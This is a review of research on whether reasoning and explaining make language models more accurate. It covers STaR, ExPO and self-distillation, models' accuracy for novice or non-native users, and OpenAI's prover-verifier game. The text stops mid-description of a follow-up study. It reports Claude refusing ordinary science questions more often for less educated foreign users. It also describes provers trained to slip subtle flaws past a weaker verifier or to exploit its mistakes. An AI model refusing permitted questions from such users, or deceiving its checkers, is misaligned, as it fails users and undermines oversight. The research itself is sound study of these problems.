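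*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,218 comparisons, from 110 papers, of models' accuracy with and without written reasoning. Written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbol-manipulation tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8 percent with it and 56.1 percent without. In the researchers' own experiments on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, up to 95 percent of the improvement came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. The researchers found that written reasoning mainly helps models carry out calculations, and that models did even better when they wrote a plan and another program did the calculations. They acknowledge that the comparisons did not give models the same amount of computation with and without written reasoning.

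Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, and many of these models have a switch that turns the reasoning off, so researchers can compare the two modes with the same weights. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning also helped three models answer simple factual questions, which have no steps to work through. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that reasoning helps a model find facts it has already learned. Models trained to reason recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5 to 15 percent of the facts they had not stored.

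Reasoning also gives a model a chance to correct itself, as Ana did when she changed her 15 to a 7. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models were more accurate than ordinary ones on four of six tests, partly because they more often reached the right answer after something went wrong along the way. When nothing went wrong, both kinds of model were right 96 to 99 percent of the time.

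On other tasks, reasoning makes little difference or does harm:

- **Judging the tone of a text.** In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), reasoning helped in 12 of 14 comparisons when models had to identify specific emotions. When they only had to say whether a film review was positive or negative, the average score fell from 91.5 to 86.7. That average also includes separate models trained to imitate another model's reasoning.
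- **Working with individual letters.** According to *SyntaxBench* (2026), reasoning made one recent model, Qwen3.6-27B, worse at a task involving palindromes. Another, Gemma4-31B, did about equally well in both modes.
- **Predicting a person's survey answers.** Accuracy changed by two percentage points at most in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), although one of the models took 21 times as long when it reasoned.
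- **Spotting impossible statistics.** *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that four models gave sources with impossible statistics about as much weight as sources with valid ones, whether or not they reasoned first.
- **Working out what other people believe.** In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), a moderate amount of reasoning worked better than either a lot or none.

Most of these models are smaller or older than the best ones now available, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the pattern makes sense. Reasoning helps when the answer depends on intermediate results that the model can get right. If a model can already classify a film review as positive without reasoning, then reasoning mostly adds chances for error.

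### Learning to predict an explanation

To improve a model's later accuracy, researchers have to train it. One approach is to train it to produce an explanation as well as an answer.

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) tried this with small neural networks that predate modern language models. Each network read two sentences and predicted whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts one that describes the adult as empty-handed. The researchers paid people to write an explanation for each of 570,000 sentence pairs, and trained networks to produce similar explanations.

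| What the network produced | Correct answers | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 84.0% | |
| Answer, then explanation | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation, then answer | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explanation, then answer (improved network) | 81.7% | 64.3% |

The researchers graded explanations by hand for the first 100 test pairs. For the networks that answered first, the researchers counted only the pairs those networks had answered correctly.

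Learning to explain did not make the answers more accurate. Explaining first made them less accurate, because a second network then chose the answer after reading only the explanation and could not correct for a wrong one. That network chose correctly 96.8 percent of the time when it read explanations written by people, so the problem was the quality of the generated explanations. Learning to explain also barely raised accuracy on two other collections of sentence pairs, from 53.3 to 53.5 percent on one and from 57.0 to 57.2 percent on the other.

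Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, had much better results with a different kind of learner. They trained agents, programs that act in a simulated world, to find the odd one out among four objects. For example, one object might be green and the rest purple, while every shape and texture appeared twice. Agents earned a reward for choosing correctly, and some also had to predict sentences describing an object's relevant features or explaining why a choice was right or wrong. These agents never received the sentences as input and didn't need them during the test.

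| Task | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, flat world | 61.9% | 91.3% |
| Odd one out, 3D world | 29.5% | 92.7% |
| Finding the relevant feature by experiment (hard version) | 24.6% | 90.5% |

In the last task, only one feature, such as colour, counted in each round. The agents could identify it by changing objects' colours, shapes or textures and seeing which choices earned a reward. Without explanations, they did no better than chance.

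Lampinen and colleagues also trained agents in rooms where the same object was the odd one out in colour, shape and texture, so the agents could use any of the three to find it. They then tested the agents in rooms where each feature pointed to a different object. Agents trained without explanations chose by colour 55 percent of the time. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape 88 percent of the time, although both groups had received the same rewards. Explanations can therefore lead an agent to the wrong feature as easily as the right one. In the vehicle experiment, explaining similarly drew people's attention to climate and away from colour.

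These agents probably gained more than Camburu's networks because they had more to learn from the explanations. The networks already had the correct answers to several hundred thousand examples. A reward shows that an agent chose correctly, but not whether colour, shape or texture made the choice correct.

Training on explanations can also help a modern language model that answers before it explains, even though an explanation can't change the answer it follows. Sin and colleagues trained ten models to predict the justification that followed an answer, but not the answer itself. The models then answered more accurately than they had with a direct prompt in 82 of 90 combinations of model and test.

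### Keeping the explanations that lead to right answers

People's explanations are expensive to collect. STaR, the method that Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the model write its own. It needs a few examples of worked reasoning and a large set of problems with an answer key, and repeats four steps:

1. The model writes an explanation and an answer for each problem.
2. A program discards every explanation that leads to a wrong answer.
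3. For each problem the model got wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and tries to write an explanation that leads there. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization.
4. The researchers train the original model on the explanations they have kept, without the hints, and use the result for the next round.

They compared GPT-J after this training with a copy they had trained to give answers alone.

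| Test | Answers only | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday multiple-choice questions | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| School mathematics problems | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

On adding numbers of up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5 percent, compared with 76.3 percent for a model trained on answers alone.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't isolate the effect of training on explanations. On the test, the STaR models reasoned before answering while the others answered at once, so the STaR models did more computation per question. The results also depended heavily on details of the training. On the everyday questions, the version without hints reached 68.8 percent when its training included the worked examples, but only 60.9 percent when it didn't, which is hardly better than training on answers alone. The version with hints still reached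 69.9 percent without the worked examples.

The answer key is also an imperfect filter. A model that guesses on a question with five options is right a fifth of the time, and the program keeps whatever reasoning came before the guess. When Zelikman and colleagues made the model's attempts more varied, it reached more right answers by bad reasoning, and training on those attempts produced worse models. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, adds that this kind of training often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Later researchers have used the same idea but replaced the key with a weaker checker's judgement or a student's success.

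### Explaining a known solution

The hints address a difficulty that also affects reinforcement learning. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares several attempts at the same problem. If every attempt is wrong, none is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) give a language model the correct answer, ask it to explain how to get there, and train it to produce that explanation from the question alone. They offer a mathematical reason to expect this to work. Suppose a model uses two approaches to a problem equally often. The first leads to the right answer 10 percent of the time and the second 50 percent, so the model is right 30 percent of the time overall. Five in six of the successful attempts use the second approach. If knowing the answer makes the model choose the second approach that often, the approach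 it chooses will lead to the right answer about 43 percent of the time.

Let X be the chance that a piece of reasoning leads to the right answer. The average of X is E[X] for ordinary reasoning and E[X²]/E[X] for reasoning chosen with the right answer already known. The second average is never smaller, because E[X²] is at least (E[X])².

The proof assumes that a model given the answer writes the kind of reasoning that would have led to it. A real model might instead write a weak argument and end with the right answer anyway. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, compare the explanations with ordinary attempts, and it judged that the explanations contained more correct steps.

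They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on competition mathematics in three ways: with GRPO alone, with GRPO plus worked solutions written by experts, and with GRPO plus worked solutions written by the model itself. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was right.

| Difficulty | GRPO alone | With expert solutions | With the model's own explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 91% | 95% | 96% |
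| Level 3 | 77% | 83% | 86% |
| Level 4 | 39% | 65% | 76% |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 2% | 12% | 23% |

Before this training, the model had solved only 9 percent of the hardest problems with 128 attempts at each. The training therefore did more than make it repeat solutions it could already find with enough attempts. All three versions used the correct answers during training, so access to them does not explain the differences.

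Surprisingly, the model learned more from its own explanations than from an expert's. Zhou and colleagues argue that training on the experts' solutions changed the model's behaviour less because the model was very unlikely to write that way itself. To compute 9!/8!, for example, the expert wrote out both products and cancelled them in one line. The model first explained what a factorial is, then noted that 9! equals 9 × 8!, and then divided. In further experiments with a different training method, the model's own explanations did better in seven of eight comparisons, and the expert solutions won the other by 53.6 to 50.2 percent. The result resembles Bisra's finding that people learn more by explaining than by receiving an explanation, but people presumably benefit for some reason other than their own wording being more probable.

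*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also uses known solutions, but the model doesn't write an explanation of them. The method, on-policy self-distillation, uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student is given only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher has a worked solution in its prompt and writes nothing. Instead, it computes the probability of each possible next word at each point in the student's attempt. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the problem is to differentiate 3x² + 2x − 5 and the student has written "6x +", the teacher will give a high probability to "2", and the student learns to do the same.

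The researchers tested three sizes of model on recent mathematics competitions. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Before training | Trained to copy solutions | GRPO (best point) | Self-distillation (end) | Self-distillation (best point) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |

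The smallest model clearly improved. For the larger two, self-distillation's advantage over GRPO depends on picking the training checkpoint with the best test score, which favours lucky results. By the end of training, the middle model was only 0.2 points better than when it started. Self-distillation used far less computation than GRPO, with one short attempt per problem instead of eight long ones.

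Copying the solutions made all three models worse. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the solutions were brief, so the models learned to reason less before answering. A correct explanation can therefore be bad training material if it teaches a model to skip steps it needs.

### Content, computation or extra information

Gekhman and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. They replaced the reasoning of one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer.

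This meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on one set of factual questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so being in reasoning mode does not fully explain the gain. The text probably helps because the model performs further calculations for every word it processes and can use the results when it answers. On the first set of questions, accuracy rose until the filler reached about 2,000 words or word pieces, then fell. No amount of filler worked as well as real reasoning.

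The rest of the benefit seems to come from the content of the reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had recalled while reasoning and removed any statement that gave away the answer. They then switched the reasoning off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. This short list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, as measured by how often at least one of several attempts was right.

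When the model's reasoning contained invented facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. Favouring attempts in which every stated fact was correct improved accuracy. This requires checking the facts separately, and the experiment used a model with access to a search engine to do so.

The content of explanations matters in training too. When Lampinen and colleagues gave agents explanations drawn at random from other situations, the agents learned no more than they did without explanations. With explanations that fitted the room but not the agent's last action, agents learned more slowly on the simple task, and the explanations didn't help at all on the experiments. Agents trained to reconstruct the whole image they saw received far more information than a sentence could carry, but still did poorly without explanations. Camburu and colleagues similarly trained networks to reproduce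 the sentences they had read. These networks did worse than the original on six of ten other language tasks, while those trained on explanations did better on four and worse on one.

So the extra material that agents predict has to be relevant, but it may not have to be an explanation. In the hard experiments, the sentences identified the feature that counted, which agents without explanations had to work out from rewards. Lampinen and colleagues think that predicting the same information in a form other than language would probably help too.

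## Do language models answer less accurately when the reader is a novice?

None of those explanations was written for a particular reader. A user can indicate one deliberately, by telling a model to explain something as if to an eleven-year-old, or accidentally, by writing in broken English. Either can affect only the model's immediate accuracy.

A novice might get a worse answer because the model reasons worse, because it simplifies a right answer into a false one, or because it withholds what it has worked out. For example, a novice might ask whether antibiotics cure a sore throat. Viruses cause most sore throats, and antibiotics help only with bacterial ones. The model might reason badly and conclude that antibiotics cure sore throats in general, or it might reason well but simplify its answer to "antibiotics don't work on sore throats" or just tell the reader to see a doctor.

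Different tests detect different failures. A multiple-choice test can't detect false simplification, because it gives the model nothing to simplify. People who rate a finished explanation can see that it is wrong, but not whether the reasoning or the wording caused the error.

### Telling the model who is reading

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested nine open models from four families on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, putting one of 162 roles before each question. Some prompts assigned the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others to the audience ("You are talking to a fireman").

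No role made the models reliably more accurate than giving them the question alone. Most roles made no difference, and some slightly reduced accuracy. Prompts that named an audience did a little better than prompts that gave the model a role, but this doesn't show that naming an audience is better than giving the question alone.

Despite its size, the study provides limited evidence about novices. Of the 162 roles, 112 are occupations. The list includes "student" and "daughter", but no beginner or small child, and the analysis of individual roles seems to combine prompts that gave the model the role of a student with prompts that had it talk to one. The models also had to reply with only an option number, so they never explained anything.

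Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen (2023) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Principled Instructions Are All You Need*. They tested 26 tips for writing prompts, including naming the audience and asking for an explanation "like I'm 11 years old". For each tip, they collected one answer to each of 20 questions with the tip and one without, and had people compare the two. They report that the tips improved the quality of GPT-4's answers by an average of 57.7 percent and their accuracy by an average of 36.4 percent.

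These averages cover all the tips, including asking for step-by-step thinking and giving worked examples, which can help regardless of who the reader is. With 20 questions per tip, a single answer moves a score by five points. The scoring is also doubtful. In one example presented as better quality, the improved prompt asks for differing viewpoints on climate change, and GPT-4 adds that human influence "might not be as significant as believed". This makes the answer longer but no more accurate. In an example presented as better correctness, GPT-4 changes its verdict on the advice "If you have work, just start working" from helpful to not helpful, which is a matter of opinion.

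*Principled Personas* (2025) reports that giving a model an expert role usually helped or made no difference, but irrelevant details such as a name or a colour often made models, including large ones, less accurate. This is a reason for caution about adding any extra detail to a prompt.

### Describing the user

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a user's short self-introduction before each question. Dr Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and fixes old cars. Dr Anika Patel is an astrophysicist who writes imperfect English. Alexei comes from a Russian village and has little education and limited English. The study used 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test that targets common misconceptions.

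On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B were all less accurate for the less educated users and the non-native speakers than when given the question alone. On the science questions, Claude was reliably less accurate for both less educated users, while GPT-4's small drops could be due to chance.

Jimmy and Dr Williams differ in much more than education, so the researchers wrote pairs of introductions that differed only in education, with the same hobbies and very similar wording. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

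| User | Claude, science | Claude, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, science | GPT-4, TruthfulQA | Llama, science | Llama, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 95.6 | 78.2 | 96.2 | 81.0 | 88.7 | 44.1 |
| American, highly educated | 94.1 | 76.5 | 95.4 | 79.9 | 67.4 | 48.5 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8 | 77.4 | 96.0 | 80.4 | 77.0 | 48.4 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 74.1 | 96.2 | 79.1 | 74.3 | 45.7 |
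| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 80.2 | 66.0 | 50.1 |

Claude's score for the less educated Iranian fell by 26 points on science and 12 on TruthfulQA, compared with about four on each for the less educated American. GPT-4 showed no reliable difference with these users, although its science score fell by two or three points with another set of less educated users. Llama did much worse on science after every introduction, and worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. On TruthfulQA it did best for the less educated Iranian. Llama's accuracy therefore seems to have depended more on whether there was an introduction than on the user's education.

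Claude lost some accuracy because it refused to answer. It refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no introduction. For example, it answered a science question about nuclear bombs correctly when the question came without an introduction, but told Alexei that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives. Poole-Dayan and colleagues list exact scores for five of these users, and Claude's accuracy for them fell by an average of 11 points across the two tests. The extra refusals come to about seven points, so they may account for more than half of the loss.

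The rest can't be false simplification, because the models only had to choose an option. It could be worse reasoning, but some of the replies suggest Claude was imitating the user. When asked about amniotic eggs, it said it had never heard of them and that its schooling had focused on practical things. The introductions were in the first person and came right before the question, so Claude may have continued in the same voice and imitated the user's ignorance too. Other replies gave the right answer in mock broken English. The researchers counted any reply that didn't choose an option as a refusal, so some of these "refusals" may have been correct answers.

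More recent evidence also suggests that models pick up a user's style. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 open models writing tasks in more and less fluent English. The models echoed the prompt's vocabulary and rhetoric, though not its misspellings, and wrote worse responses to the least fluent prompts. The study tested writing quality, so it doesn't show that the models made more factual mistakes.

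The introductions in Poole-Dayan's study were mostly written by a language model and read like caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effects. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a question. But some chatbots now store information about their users and add it to later conversations, so a model may have a description of a user who hasn't introduced herself in the current one.

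Real novices may also get worse answers because they are more likely to suggest wrong ones. *Check My Work?* (2025) simulated students asking for help and found that accuracy fell by up to 15 percent when the student mentioned a wrong answer and rose when the student mentioned the right one. An expert who made the same wrong suggestion might get an equally bad answer.

### Writing for a school grade

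Naming a school grade in a prompt can affect accuracy through simpler writing only if the model writes more simply, and models often don't. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had recent models answer each of 98 scientific questions for five kinds of reader, from a college student to a senior researcher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlled jargon best, but its use of jargon increased with each step up in reader expertise for only 46 percent of the questions. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were correct.

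*Classroom AI* (Oh, Whang and colleagues, 2026) found that models told to answer for young children usually wrote above the children's level. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini into six versions, each for a different range of grades, and these hit the intended level far more often than prompted models did. On 10,876 multiple-choice science questions, the six versions were about as accurate as the original model.

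The model therefore seems to have lost little knowledge by learning to write simply. But a model can choose the right option and still write a misleading explanation. Oh and colleagues also had people, mostly university students, rate the accuracy of the explanations. The ratings were high for every grade, though a rater who doesn't know the subject well could easily miss a subtle mistake.

*EduAdapt* (Naeem, El Mekki and Abdul-Mageed, 2025) named the pupil's grade in each prompt and tested nine open models on science questions for that grade. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for three of them.

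| Model | Grades 1–2 | Grades 9–12 |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-1.7B | 37.4% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.0% | 83.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 86.2% | 86.3% |

The questions differed along with the readers, so the smallest model's result is not strong evidence that young readers make models less accurate. A model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, few of which suited young children. To isolate the effect of the reader, researchers would have to ask the same questions with different grades in the prompt.

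### What simplifying leaves out

Studies of text simplification look directly at how meaning changes, because they compare the simple version with a source. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) classifies the errors in 2,659 simplified texts:

| Error | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Lost information | 19.6% |
| Unfaithful to the source | 13.5% |
| Overgeneralised | 11.5% |
| Factual hallucination | 0.9% |

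The models rarely made up facts, but their other errors can mislead too. If a source says that antibiotics seldom help with a sore throat, a model that drops "seldom" and writes "antibiotics don't work on sore throats" is overgeneralising, and its claim is false for someone with a bacterial infection.

A simplified answer can lose precision without being wrong. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers found a model's simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgments. The model sometimes replaced technical terms such as "NP-hard", which has an exact mathematical meaning, with vaguer phrases. Calling an NP-hard problem "very hard" is fair enough for a beginner, but a computer scientist would learn much less from that phrase than from "NP-hard".

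Simple writing can also be accurate, at least when the model has a reliable text to work from. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports that the systems that rewrote medical abstracts most fluently were generally also rated highly factual. Like the eighth-graders with their textbook, these systems had a correct source, which a model lacks when it answers a child's question from memory.

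Simple answers may also contain more mistakes because they are shorter. In Panigrahi and August's experiment, models usually wrote less for less expert readers. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found that telling models to be brief made 11 of 17 significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20 percent. Many of the questions came from satirical articles. One was about which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A model limited to a few words may just answer "Italy" because it has no room to explain that the story is a joke.

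Le Jeune and colleagues varied the length of the answer but not the reader. They used other language models as judges, and people checked a sample. If the loss of accuracy comes from brevity, a user could avoid it by asking for simple words without asking for a short answer.

### Reasoning before writing for the reader

Before answering, many current models reason in text that the reader doesn't see. The main experiments on roles, user descriptions and brevity don't show what happens in that case, because Zheng and colleagues told models to give only an option, as did Poole-Dayan and colleagues, and Le Jeune and colleagues left out reasoning models.

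Private reasoning should help most when simple wording is what makes answers less accurate, because the model can reason in technical terms, with as many steps as it needs, and then simplify the result for a child. But simplifying can still turn a correct conclusion into a false sentence. The model may also reason correctly and then withhold the answer as unsuitable for the reader. And the description of the reader is still in the prompt while the model reasons, so it can affect the reasoning.

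The available evidence is indirect. Berenstein (2025) reports in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* that reasoning models were better than others at rejecting false claims that users stated outright, but no better when a question assumed something false, as the one about French institutions does. The reasoning models were also trained differently from the others, so the improvement may not come from reasoning.

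A direct test would ask one model the same questions, once for a novice reader and once for an expert, with reasoning on and off, and grade both its private conclusion and its final answer. If the model privately concluded that antibiotics help only with bacterial sore throats but told the novice that they never help with a sore throat, the error would come from simplifying the answer. If its private conclusion was wrong for the novice but right for the expert, the description of the reader would have made its reasoning worse.

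## Does training a model to be checkable by a weaker one cost accuracy?

Telling a model who its reader is changes only its prompt. Researchers can also use a weaker model as the reader during training, so that its judgement of each solution helps determine how the stronger model's weights change. If having to convince a less able reader makes a reasoner more accurate, models trained this way should become more accurate.

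*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) reports the main experiment of this kind, which was run at OpenAI. The researchers trained a large model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school word problems that a much smaller model from the same family, the verifier, could check. Their aim was legibility, meaning that people could check the work of models more capable than themselves, and they used the small model to stand in for those people.

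### What counts as checkable

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two properties:

- **Completeness.** For every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness.** The verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

A verifier that accepts everything will never turn down a correct solution, but it isn't sound. One that rejects everything is sound but useless.

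Let x be a problem, z a solution, and π(x) the solution that prover π writes. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if z's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score from 0 to 1.

- Completeness: correct(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1 for every x.
- Soundness: for every x and every prover π′ of the same kind, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if its reasoning is bad. No real model meets either condition perfectly, so the researchers settled for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that is seldom fooled by a limited set of attacks.

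### How the game works

The researchers divided their problems into two halves, one for training the prover and one for training the verifier, and had an answer key for both. The game then runs in rounds:

1. The prover writes many solutions to the verifier's problems, some of them wrong.
2. The verifier trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem and learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
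3. The prover trains by reinforcement learning on its own half of the problems. Each time, the prompt gives it one of two roles with equal probability. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that do.
4. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data, and the next round starts with fresh copies of both models.

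In both roles, the prover is prompted to write a detailed explanation that will help a user learn to solve the problem. In the sneaky role, it is also prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Sneaky solutions give the verifier difficult training examples. Once a trick has worked, it is added to the verifier's training data, so the prover has to find a different one in the next round.

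Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has the right goal in theory. They assume the verifier commits to a way of judging and the prover then responds as well as it can. If the prover could be any function from problems to solutions, the game would have a stable outcome, in which neither side can do better, exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. But real models can't represent every function, and training isn't guaranteed to reach such an outcome.

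### The reward

For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions in one role. Let V be the verifier's score for one of them and V′ that score minus the batch average. The reward is:

- c × h × V′ if V′ is greater than 0
- −1 otherwise

Here c is 1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, while h is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A solution gets a fixed penalty unless it convinces the verifier more than the prover's average attempt does. If it does, a helpful prover gains by being right and loses by being wrong, and the reverse holds for a sneaky prover. A more convincing solution brings a larger gain or loss.

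The scores below are invented to show how this works for a batch of four.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Wrong but plausible | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Right but hard to follow | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong and muddled | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that is hard to follow gets −1, worse than the −0.2 for a plausible wrong one. The researchers chose these scores to prioritize convincing the verifier over being right.

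The researchers also tried a reward that puts correctness first, giving a helpful prover the verifier's score for a right answer and a low fixed score for a wrong one. This version trained less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Their main results therefore come from a reward that sometimes penalises right answers, which may be one reason the prover lost accuracy.

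### Shawna's father

OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), shows how the prover's solutions to one problem changed. The problem is to find the age of Shawna's father, given that Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the father is five times as old as Shawna.

| When | The helpful prover's solution, in outline |
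|---|---|
| Before the game | Shawna is 3² = 9. Her father is 9 × 5 = 45. |
| Round 1 | The problem says Aliya is 3. It says Shawna is three times as old, so she is 3 × 3 = 9. It says her father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 5 × 9 = 45. |
| Round 5 | Aliya is 3. Shawna is three times as old, so she is 3 × 3 = 9. Her father is five times as old, so he is 5 × 9 = 45. |

The first solution is the shortest but the hardest to check. Shawna's age is three times Aliya's, and it equals 3² only because Aliya is 3. If Aliya were 4, squaring her age would give 16, but Shawna would be 12. A reader can't tell from "3²" whether the prover understood the problem. The later solutions state each fact before using it, and the one from round 5 does so with less repetition.

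All three solutions give the right answer, so the example shows a gain in legibility and none in accuracy.

### Half the gain

Across the whole test, the helpful prover became more accurate from round to round. Its solutions stayed readable, and people checking them under time pressure judged them about as accurately as they had judged the original model's.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. This model became more accurate than the helpful prover, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one response, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. People made more mistakes when checking them.

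According to OpenAI, training with the prover-verifier game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at about 60 percent for the game and 80 percent for correctness alone, so the legibility tax, the accuracy lost by training the model to be checkable, was around 20 percentage points. Together, the two reports imply that the starting model got about 40 percent right.

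The prover's reward also depended on an answer key, so the improvement from 40 to 60 percent doesn't show that explaining to a weaker audience makes a model more accurate. The model trained with a key and no audience improved twice as much, which left it more accurate than the one trained with an audience.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from learning to deceive the verifier rather than from having to be clear to it, because the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts. Half of the prover's training rewarded it for being wrong, while the other model was rewarded only for being right. In each round, the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the shared weights may be the cause.

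The improvement between rounds has at least two possible explanations. Every round starts with a fresh copy of the prover, so the prover in round 5 has learned nothing from the earlier rounds. But its verifier has been trained on more tricks, and this more discerning audience may have made the prover more accurate. That would fit the research on accountability, in which people think more carefully when they expect to justify themselves to someone well informed. However, later rounds also ran longer, and the extra training may explain the improvement instead. The researchers stopped a round when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions had become as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones, which took more training each time. They saw no obvious difference in rounds of fixed length, but they did not set out to separate the two explanations.

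### How weak can the checker be?

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size, which they measured by the amount of computation that went into its initial training.

| Verifier's computation, relative to the prover's | What happened to the helpful prover |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable, and the prover became inaccurate and hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Accuracy developed in much the same way throughout this range |
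| Equal | The prover was accurate but hard to follow |

When trained with the smallest verifier, the prover opens one solution to the problem about Shawna's father with repeated promises to introduce "useful notations" and "useful concepts". It then multiplies 3 by 5 to get 190 and concludes that somebody paid 385 dollars. A verifier that can't follow arithmetic can't reward the prover for getting it right, so the prover learns to write whatever gets a high score.

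When the verifier was the same size as the prover, the prover was accurate, but the verifier didn't become harder to fool over the rounds. The researchers suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself.

A weaker audience therefore helped legibility up to a point, but these results don't suggest that it helped accuracy. The researchers also ran a version of the game with no roles, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. The prover's accuracy peaked higher with larger, stronger verifiers, then collapsed once the prover learned to exploit their mistakes.

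The researchers adjusted the mix of training data for a verifier 1,000 times smaller than the prover and used the same mix for the other sizes. They acknowledge that better settings might have improved the results for the smallest and largest verifiers. The evidence also comes from a single collection of grade-school problems that are easy for the best current models, so it can't show how much accuracy would be lost on problems that are hard for them.

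### No room for rough work

In the game, the prover writes a solution to reach its answer, and the verifier reads that solution to judge the answer. These two purposes can conflict. Solving a problem by two methods and comparing the results makes a solver more likely to catch a mistake, but a reader who is only checking the answer will find one clean method easier to follow. The model trained for correctness alone solved problems in several ways, which may have made it more accurate.

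The prover had to work out its answer in the same text that had to be easy to check, with no separate place for rough work. Kirchner and colleagues say that this may have limited its accuracy, and that their measurement may therefore overstate the trade-off between accuracy and checkability. They propose training one model to find the answer and another to turn its reasoning into a solution that people can check.

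Kim and Lee built such a system. Their solver is Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, which they trained by reinforcement learning for correct answers alone and then left unchanged. A second copy of Llama-2, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's rough solution, and rewrites the solution for a smaller verifier, Qwen2-1.5B. The translator also has two roles:

- **Faithful.** It must keep the solver's answer. If that answer is right, it earns more by being more convincing.
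- **Sneaky.** It receives the correct answer as well and must argue convincingly for a different one.

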